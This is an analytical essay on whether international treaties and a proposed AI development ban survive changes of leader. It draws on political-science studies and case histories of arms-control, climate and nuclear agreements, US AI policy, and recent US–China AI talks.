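Seizing a foreign company's property resembles the temptation payoff, T, more closely than starting a military dispute does, because the government gains an asset at once but loses investors' trust for years. Li (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment*, analysed actual seizures in 63 developing countries and found that democracies expropriated less often than autocracies.

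Something must outweigh the effect of turnover, because democracies expropriated less even though their leaders usually have less time in office. Courts and legislatures can block a seizure, and voters or local firms may object to one. Foreign investors also choose where to invest, so countries that rarely expropriate may have more property worth taking, which makes the democratic record more impressive. Selection could work the other way if investors in autocracies keep their assets mobile or out of reach.

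The claim that short horizons cause defection therefore has the weakest statistical support of the three. It may still be true, but the data show that any such effect is small enough for other features of a government to obscure, at least for the kinds of agreement researchers have been able to count.

### When the new leader has new supporters

Other studies use data on turnover to test whether an agreement outlasts the leader who made it. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, McGillivray and Smith (2004) used data on trade between pairs of countries to test their theory of leader-specific punishment. They divided governments by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Trade stayed fairly constant when leaders changed in democracies, which have large coalitions, but fell when leaders changed in autocracies.

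They then looked at pairs of states whose trade had dropped well below its historical level, which they treated as a sign of poor relations. These drops were rarer between two democracies. Trade recovered when an autocracy in one of these pairs changed its leader, but a change of leader in a democracy had much less effect.

These patterns match the theory, but autocracies often change leaders through coups, revolts and wars, which can disrupt trade whoever ends up in charge. Such disruption explains the recovery less well, although trade that has fallen unusually far often rebounds on its own. Countries also file and face more complaints at the World Trade Organization after a change of leader, and the increase is much larger for non-democracies.

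Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, recorded whether each new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader, and then examined whether countries maintained their military alliances. Non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early after a change in the leader's supporters, but in democracies such a change made no clear difference.

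The result bears on a common worry that democracies change leaders too often to make credible long-term promises. But governments choose their allies, and if democracies form alliances mainly when both main political parties approve, their alliances will survive elections because of that shared support. A pact that one president pushed through against strong opposition might not survive them. Most allies also have little to gain from leaving in peacetime, whereas a state in an AI ban would be giving up something valuable every year.

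Votes in the UN General Assembly are useful for studying how new leaders change foreign policy because nearly every country votes every year. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that policy is most likely to change when a new leader relies on different groups for support than the last leader did, and find this effect mainly outside democracies. Smith (2016) also finds that turnover shifts votes most in non-democracies where leaders depend on small coalitions. These countries tend to move towards a neutral position relative to the United States, so a new autocrat may be friendlier to it than a hostile predecessor but cooler than a friendly one.

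Outside pressure doesn't seem to prevent these shifts. According to Old Dominion University, DiLorenzo and Rooney found that new leaders changed their countries' UN votes under a wide range of international conditions. But General Assembly votes are very easy to change. Arms purchases, which involve training, spare parts and long contracts, are steadier. Data from 1950 to 2022 don't support the idea that new leaders, even those with new supporters, order fewer weapons from their country's existing suppliers. An AI ban might be similarly hard to change if companies and agencies had invested heavily in complying with it.

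*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) examines legal compliance with commitments meant to integrate capital markets. It finds that a government's likelihood of complying changed when its executive shifted to the left or right of the previous one. Earlier statistical models of treaty compliance left out these shifts, and so treated a country's preferences as more stable than they were.

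This is the most direct evidence that a change of political direction can undermine a promise even in a country that holds elections. But left and right have known and opposing views on capital controls, which makes an effect easier to find here. Voters also tend to remove governments during economic crises, when any government would be tempted to restrict the movement of money. Parties don't yet divide as neatly over AI, and the effect of a new party on an AI ban would depend on whether they start to.

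Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, give two reasons why democracies are more consistent in foreign policy. Candidates who need broad support have less incentive to promise a sharp break, and rules that require leaders to share power make such a break harder to carry out. Both reasons apply less where a president can act alone, as American presidents often can when withdrawing from agreements.

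In the United States, it is hard to separate the effect of a new leader from that of a new coalition, because six of the seven changes of president between January 1989 and January 2025 also brought the other party to power. The exception was George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Ronald Reagan. In China, one party has governed throughout, so a measure based on party would record no change of coalition when Xi replaced Hu, although power within the party shifted a good deal. The average non-democracy becomes less predictable when the coalition supporting its leader changes, so an American negotiator should worry more about which faction follows Xi than about the succession itself.

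The claim that coalitions matter more than leaders is the best supported of the three, with evidence from alliances, UN votes and financial commitments. It holds most clearly for autocracies. The average effect in democracies is small, but that average covers many parliamentary governments and may not apply well to a presidency where almost every new president comes from a different party than the last.

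The prospect of a new leader can even help preserve peace. PRI's *The leftovers* (2021) describes work by Schub that starts from the running costs of peace, such as the money needed to maintain a military balance. A state might fight to escape those costs, but waiting becomes more attractive if its rival may soon have a more accommodating leader. A government frustrated by inspections under an AI ban might likewise put up with a difficult partner until the next election or party congress, provided that a breakout couldn't settle the contest in the meantime.

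### Who leaves international organisations

Open withdrawal is the outcome most like a formal exit from an AI ban. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits since 1914, or between four and five a year across hundreds of organisations. Their earlier statistical work covered 188 withdrawals from 1945 to 2014 and tested explanations based on domestic politics, geopolitics and the organisations themselves. The geopolitical explanations had the most support, as countries were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had diverged from those of other members. Nationalism was not the main driver, although later estimates give it a larger role.

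Preferences can diverge because the world changes or because the government does, so this finding doesn't rule out leadership as a cause. United Nations University (2026) cites two recent cases that followed changes of government. Three military-run states left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, and a year later President Trump ordered American withdrawal from dozens of organisations. The statistics are a better guide than conspicuous cases like these to how often new governments stay in, and most new governments don't withdraw from any organisation.

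Countries often leave international organizations to bargain. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe exit as a costly way to negotiate for institutional change, and their newer data suggest that many departures are temporary. Most departing states keep paying their dues during the notice period. A president who gave notice of leaving an AI ban might therefore want a higher limit on computing power or a different inspectorate, and the other parties could use the notice period to find out whether this is so.

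Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally kill international organisations, because most can carry on without any one member. An AI ban couldn't carry on in the same way without the United States or China. Even a temporary exit would do more harm than leaving a fisheries commission and catching some extra fish, because a country that left the ban for three years might return with the system it was meant to prevent.

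These data on withdrawals don't include secret violations. A government that wanted to build forbidden AI would have good reason to stay in the agreement, since leaving would alert its rivals. Low rates of withdrawal are therefore weak evidence that members comply, and weakest as evidence against a secret breakout, which supporters of a ban fear most.

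## Case histories of treaties and AI policies after a change of leader

Counts of withdrawals don't show why each government left or what it lost by leaving. The table lists seven agreements with well-documented histories. The third column counts the later US presidents who kept each agreement for their whole time in office. For the landmine convention, it counts Finnish prime ministers instead.

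| Agreement | In force | Successors who kept it | Notice required | Who left, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 5 | 6 months | George W. Bush, first year of first term |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 4 | 6 months | Trump, third year of first term |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 (US) | 0 | None | Trump, second year of first term |
| Paris Agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 (US) | 0 both times | 12 months, after an initial 3 years | Trump, first year of each term |
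| New START | 2011–2026 | 2 | 3 months | Nobody; it expired |
| Ottawa landmine convention | 2012–2026 (Finland) | 4 | 6 months | Finland's parliament, June 2025 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | 9 | 3 months | No US exit |

If a short horizon were the main reason for leaving, presidents would leave mostly in their last years in office, but none of these exits fits that pattern. Only the second exit from the Paris Agreement came from a president who couldn't run again, and Trump had already left the agreement once when he could. But these exits were all public, and a leader near the end of a term might still cheat in secret.

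### Two missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May 1972. Finke thinks the treaty resembled an AI agreement because it restrained future technology as well as existing weapons, and because each side gave up a possible military advantage. Ronald Reagan began a large missile-defence programme in 1983, but neither he nor the next two presidents withdrew from the treaty.

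A new Soviet leader also corrected the treaty's worst known breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. A successor could likewise admit to an oversized data centre and dismantle it.

George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it stopped the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. A changed threat explains part of this decision. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and in 1998 North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan. But Bill Clinton faced much the same threat in 2000 and put off deploying a missile defence, whereas Bush had campaigned on building one. The change in presidents' preferences therefore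 probably mattered more than the change in threat.

Withdrawing from the ABM Treaty did the United States little immediate harm. Russia renounced START II, which had never taken effect, but three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended it had signed a new agreement with Bush to cut nuclear warheads. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. If that was their real purpose, much of the harm came nine years after Bush left office, and an impatient president would have given it little weight when deciding to withdraw. A patient president who thought the treaty obsolete might also have withdrawn.

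The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Of the cases in the table, this one later came closest to a secret breakout. According to American intelligence officials, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, about a decade after the tests began. Russia denied any violation.

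A short horizon can't easily explain Russia's behaviour, because Putin had already led the country for years and expected to continue. If the American account is right, the case fits the earlier finding that slow detection most tempts a leader who will still be in office to benefit before the violation is detected. The threat to the United States had also changed. Trump cited Russia's missile and complained that the treaty left China free to build as many missiles of this kind as it liked.

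Leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did Trump little harm, since America's NATO allies blamed Russia and supported the decision. The United States tested a missile of a range the treaty had banned 16 days after it ended. The harm to Europe may come later, because Russia said in August 2025 that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

### Deals that a successor tried to restore

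Iran, the European Union and six powers, including the United States and China, agreed on the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama treated the deal as a political commitment and didn't ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty, which would have required the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could simply revoke it.

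Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. In a CNN poll that month, 63 percent of Americans opposed leaving, so majority support didn't create an audience cost large enough to save the agreement. Iran's behaviour had not changed much since 2015, and Trump had attacked the deal throughout the 2016 campaign, so the obvious explanation is that his preferences differed from his predecessor's. One of his complaints was that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, which suggests that he gave some weight to the years after he left office.

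Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal's limit was 3.67 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Joe Biden wanted to restore the deal, but more than a year of talks failed. Iran's negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal, which Biden had no power to give. Iran had also gained experience with advanced centrifuges that no agreement could take away. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed its main enrichment sites.

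Leader-specific punishment works only if a new leader can restore cooperation. In Iran's case, the new US president tried and failed, partly because Iran expected another change of US president and partly because Iranian engineers couldn't unlearn what they knew. Both obstacles would be at least as serious after a country had trained a forbidden AI model.

The Paris Agreement on climate change was much easier to rejoin. Obama brought the United States into it in 2016, again without a Senate vote. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but the agreement doesn't allow notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and leaving takes another year after notice. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden applied to return on his first day in office, and the United States was a party again 107 days after it left. Trump gave notice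 again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later.

The climate threat had not receded between these dates, so the changes resulted from which party held power. Leaving also had few consequences. The agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it, so a president can abandon its aims without leaving, and loses mainly goodwill by leaving. Finke notes that no other country has withdrawn, but many of those that stayed have missed its deadlines. New emissions plans were due by February 2025, and only 57 of 194 countries had submitted them by September.

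### An expired treaty and a changed threat

New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Neither country gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty expired in February 2026, the latest date its text permitted.

New START nearly ended in 2021, when its original term was due to expire on 5 February, 16 days after Biden's inauguration. Trump's administration had spent much of 2020 asking for extra conditions, while Biden accepted the full five-year extension within a week of taking office. If the term had ended three weeks earlier, Trump would have decided the treaty's future after losing the election. Russia stopped participating in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but said it would keep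 to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired, but the two governments never formally agreed to do so.

The war and China's growing arsenal had changed the threat each side saw. According to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a modernised agreement that includes China. But China, with just over 600 warheads, has less reason to accept limits than the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each.

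An expiry date also lets a leader abandon an agreement without breaking a promise, so voters have nothing to punish. A fixed term is therefore a poor way to hold an impatient leader to a ban, because the leader can wait for it to expire and blame the other side for failed talks.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. They announced no limits on weapons. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

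The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The threat from Russia explains these withdrawals far better than any change of leader. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18 and the lower house of Poland's by 413 to 15, and many of the politicians who voted to leave belonged to parties that had kept to the convention while in government. A more patient government would have had the same reason to leave, since a long border with Russia needs defending for decades. The main consequence for the five states was criticism from humanitarian organisations and other members.

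The convention's exit rule may have encouraged them to leave early. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. A government that fears an attack therefore has to leave before the attack comes. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension. An AI ban that barred states from leaving during a crisis might similarly cause nervous governments to leave at the first sign of one.

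### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers and commits every other member not to build nuclear weapons. About 190 states belong to it, and only North Korea has withdrawn. North Korea first gave notice in 1993 but reversed the decision before it took effect, then left in 2003. Many members, including the United States, don't accept that the 2003 withdrawal was valid.

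The treaty survived so many changes of leader in large part because it required little of its members. Most had no realistic way to build a bomb, and many of those that could, such as Germany and Japan, had an American security guarantee. A government that started a programme would need years to build a usable weapon, and its neighbours might respond with programmes of their own. In the repeated game, T (the payoff from cheating while others comply) was barely above R (the payoff when everyone complies) for most members, and the gains from cheating came late.

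The NPT could also have expired. It originally had a 25-year term, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it, and in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Since then, no government has had to persuade its parliament or its rivals to renew the treaty, and a leader who wants out has to withdraw openly.

Changes of leader have brought more countries into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than out of it. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after elected civilians had replaced military rulers. F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's last white president, took office in 1989, had the country's six nuclear weapons dismantled and joined the treaty in 1991. Some historians think he wanted to prevent the government that followed apartheid from having the weapons. If so, he is a rare example of a leader who gave up a weapon partly because he expected to leave power soon. In treaty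 models, present-biased governments want to bind their successors for much the same reason.

The best-documented secret violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came from long-serving leaders. Saddam Hussein in Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and the Kim family in North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons while their countries belonged to the treaty, and none of them faced an election they could lose. A programme that takes ten years to produce a weapon suits a ruler who expects to still be in power when it is finished. These rulers also had unusual enemies and few domestic critics, so long tenure may not have caused the cheating, but their record suggests that long tenure alone is not enough to make a leader keep an agreement.

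The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons under the NPT, but an AI ban would require the United States and China to stop doing something at which they lead the world. The NPT's long life is therefore better evidence about whether smaller states would stay in a ban than about whether its two most important members would.

### What slows an exit

American presidents can leave most treaties more easily than they can join them. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but has no rule for ending one. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. Members of the House sued in 2002 over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and a federal judge dismissed that case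 too. Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own authority.

Congress has tried to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members make unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. Trump's administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that Congress couldn't restrict the president this way. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested this law in court. A similar clause in the law approving an AI ban would at least make withdrawal slower and more public, but the president could still stop cooperating with inspectors while the country formally remained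 a member.

Courts elsewhere have been stricter. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice of leaving the European Union. A month later, a South African court stopped that country's government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature has the constitutional power to end treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's leaders, so needing its consent is unlikely to delay them.

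Ratified treaties in the table lasted much longer than deals that Obama made without the Senate. The ABM, INF and New START treaties lasted an average of about 25 years, while the Iran deal lasted 28 months and the first US period in the Paris Agreement lasted four years. Ratification probably helps, because it takes votes from both parties and makes the agreement harder to dismiss as one president's project. But Obama avoided the Senate because he expected to lose there, so the two deals were already more fragile than the treaties.

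SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, is a counterexample. Carter signed it in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Reagan had called it fatally flawed while campaigning against Carter, yet his administration largely observed it until 1986. Breaking the limits early would have freed the Soviet Union, which was better placed to expand its missile force, so the agreement served Reagan's interests too.

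A long notice period can leave the final decision to the next president, because under general treaty law a government may cancel its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. The next table shows how late the president elected in 2028 could give notice and still be in office when the withdrawal took effect, assuming one term ending on 20 January 2033.

| Notice period | Example | Latest date for notice | Share of the term in which notice takes effect before the end |
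|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START | 20 October 2032 | 94% |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 20 September 2032 | 92% |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty | 20 July 2032 | 88% |
| 12 months | Scher and colleagues' draft | 20 January 2032 | 75% |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 20 January 2031 | 50% |

The length of a notice period can determine whether the next leader is able to cancel a withdrawal. In May 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and in July he gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO). The treaty required six months' notice, so that exit took effect 19 days after he lost the election, and Biden decided not to try to rejoin. The WHO required a year, and Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office. Trump gave the WHO notice again in January 2025, at the start of a full term, and was still in office when the exit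 took effect.

The four-month notice period that Finke proposes for an AI agreement is shorter than roughly 70 percent of those in a sample of 86 international agreements. A short period helps members respond when an outsider catches up, but it also lets a president near the end of a term complete a withdrawal. An agreement could use four months when an outsider is building a forbidden system and a year or more in other cases, if inspectors rather than the withdrawing government decided which applied.

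Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could qualify. Finke also warns that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to violate the agreement, so leaving out the right to withdraw could lead to more secret violations.

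The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, had stricter exit terms than most later arms treaties. No member could end it before the end of 1936, and ending it required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date, and it expired then. Finke considers the treaty relatively successful. The other navies had two years' warning that the limits would end, but the delay didn't change Japan's mind, because the Japanese governments of those years wanted parity with Britain and the United States.

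Finke recommends an initial term of five years. If governments couldn't agree by then on the conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An agreement that began in January 2029 would come up for decision in January 2034 and, if extended, again in January 2036, at the start of an election year. Finke describes only one extension, but if governments could repeat it, a ban would need eight extensions to last at least 20 years. If each had a 90 percent chance of agreement, the chance of getting all eight would be 43 percent. The NPT's history is a reason for making continuation the default instead, so that a ban stays in force unless governments decide to end it.

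### American AI policy from Biden to Trump

Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and a president can revoke one without notice. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

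Trump revoked the order on the first day of his last term, so the revocation is consistent with almost any theory of how a leader's time horizon affects policy. The difference in preferences between the two presidents explains it well enough. Trump regarded the order as a burden on American companies, and three days later he signed another that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. Revoking the order did him no obvious political harm, and most voters had probably never heard of the reporting rule.

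Trump's policy then shifted without a change of leader. On 29 September 2026, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

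The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to Biden in July 2023, and a later president could ignore it just as easily. But the companies may keep their auditors whoever is president if customers, insurers or investors come to expect them, which would give the accord an advantage over an executive order. Nobody can yet tell whether that will happen, because the first deadline has not passed.

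Restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have survived better than Biden's order, though they have changed often. Biden introduced them in October 2022. Trump kept the basic policy but in December 2025 allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. In November 2026 his Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both parties see China as a rival, so the restrictions have support that rules on American companies lacked. That is discouraging for an AI ban, which would need both parties to accept limits on the United States in return for limits on China.

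### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had 65 days left in office, and his party had just lost the election. Neither leader gave up anything by making the promise, since neither government wanted to let a computer make that decision. In December 2024 Congress put a similar principle for American forces into its annual defence law, which gave the idea a basis in domestic law that didn't depend on Biden.

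The statement's present standing is unclear. Neither government appears to have renounced it, but Trump's administration has presented its own understanding with China as something new. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. That understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account, as AsiaOne reported it, doesn't mention the 2024 statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

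The two governments therefore reached a broader version of the same idea only after two years and a change of president. The idea may have outlasted Biden because it served both countries' interests. If so, its survival is weak evidence of how either country would treat a promise it was tempted to break. In January 2022 Russia joined the other recognised nuclear powers in repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war, and the next month it invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

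Talks between the American and Chinese governments have been less durable than their statements. Officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round while Biden was president. The two countries last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Arms Control Association reports that China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Both sets of talks stalled while Biden and Xi were still in office, so a change of leader can't have been the cause.

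Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

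None of these measures limits AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to report. A channel also works only if both sides use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

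The leaders' stated aims also differ. Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump had told reporters earlier that month that whoever wins with AI wins (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks must not drift towards global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). An administration with these views might still share warnings about accidents, but it would be unlikely to sign a ban.

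Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help prepare for a ban, because inspectors would need tests that both governments trusted. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump's successor will probably be the first new leader to decide whether these arrangements continue.

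### The treaties that leaders didn't sign

Lessons from past treaties are subject to selection bias, because leaders rarely sign agreements they expect to fail. The agreements they sign are therefore sturdier than the ones they might have signed. In a hypothetical case, half of all possible agreements have a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year and half have a 20 percent chance. Leaders can roughly tell them apart, and they sign 90 percent of the sturdy ones and 10 percent of the fragile ones. The average annual risk is then 11 percent for all possible agreements but 3.8 percent for newly signed ones. Someone who used the 3.8 percent figure for a typical unsigned proposal would greatly underestimate its risk of collapse.

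In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related suggestion that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. An AI ban that stopped the most valuable technology in the world would require states to give up a great deal, so the NPT's record with countries that never wanted a bomb would be a poor guide to whether states would comply.

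Leaders also choose exit rules to suit the agreement. Governments that distrust each other, or expect their own preferences to change, will ask for short notice periods and fixed terms. If agreements with such terms fail more often, the terms may not be the cause. The same problem affects the comparison of ratified treaties with Obama's two deals, and seven cases are too few to resolve it.

Selection can also make treaties look weaker than they are. Histories of arms control focus on the treaties that ended, while hundreds of agreements on subjects such as aviation and postal services pass from one government to the next unnoticed. When leaders sign an agreement to bind a successor they distrust, as de Klerk may have done, that agreement is also likely to come under strain early.

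## Case histories of agencies that outlast leaders

Presidents who sign a treaty soon leave office, but many of the officials who carry it out stay. A 40-year-old inspector with a secure job might expect 20 more years in the same field. If such officials had a say in whether a state kept an AI ban, the state might be more patient than its leader.

Career officials who expect to live with the consequences of a breakout may resist it or leak it. A law can give them a power, such as licensing data centres, that a president needs months to take back. Scheduled inspections and reports continue until somebody orders them stopped, and other people notice the order. Written advice that a breakout is likely to fail gives legislators and journalists a reason to object, which makes it harder to leave the agreement.

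Delay alone doesn't make an impatient leader want to comply, because it postpones the gain and the punishment equally. But a slow procedure, such as a long notice period, may leave the decision to a successor. A leader with a retention probability, q, of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of losing office within a year and a 36 percent chance within two. Political damage deters such a leader directly, as audience costs do.

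### The central-bank model

The standard example of delegation is the independent central bank. A government may promise low inflation but be tempted to let prices rise unexpectedly, since that briefly increases employment. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

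In a simple version of the model, each point of surprise inflation raises employment by one point. The government wants employment 4 points above what the economy can sustain, and it gives equal weight to its employment and inflation targets. Average inflation is then 4 percent, and policy offsets half of any shock to employment. A central banker who gives inflation four times as much weight lowers the average to 1 percent but offsets only a fifth of each shock. Rogoff concludes that the ideal central banker places a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

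Rogoff's banker resists temptation without needing a longer horizon, because the banker has different priorities. The same could be true of an official in charge of an AI ban. With an effective discount factor of 0.776, a leader who values mutual restraint at one unit a year more than mutual racing gives in when the temptation payoff reaches 10. An equally impatient official would hold out if that difference were just over two units a year. The drawback is also similar, because such an official might refuse to relax the ban even when an outsider was months away from building a forbidden system.

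The central bank model applies only partly to national security. A central bank sets the interest rate itself, but an agency enforcing a ban would not control the armed forces and classified laboratories where a breakout might happen. Governments publish inflation figures every month and bond markets react within minutes, whereas a secret training run produces no such signal. A central banker's mistake may cause a recession, but the damage from wrongly refusing to answer a rival's breakout could be permanent. Leaders would therefore insist on making the final decision in an emergency, and a leader who wanted to leave the ban would be quick to declare one.

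Even central banks depend on legislatures being slow to take their powers back. On average, about a tenth of them face political pressure, and inflation tends to be higher in the countries where this happens. Delegation probably works better for the narrow, checkable parts of a ban, such as licensing large data centres and keeping a register of chips, than for the decision to stay in the ban.

### Inspectors and standing commissions

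The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to bombs. Between 1957 and 2025 it had six directors general, while the United States had 13 presidents. The agency normally limits professional staff to seven years, so few of its inspectors spend a whole career there. Its continuity comes mostly from rules, records and cameras, and from the office each member must maintain to account for its own nuclear material.

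The IAEA aims to detect within a month the loss of enough unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The goal is three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These lags are shorter than the two years that even a leader with an after-office weight, α, of 0 tolerates in the repeated game at the standard payoffs. But the goals apply only to material that governments declare. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme elsewhere on the same site. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

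Governments can stop inspections, though rarely without being noticed. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors about two weeks before it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. The IAEA could not prevent either change of policy, but other governments learned of it at once. An AI inspectorate with permanent access to data centres could provide the same warning, but it would be much less useful if forbidden training could be moved to an undeclared site.

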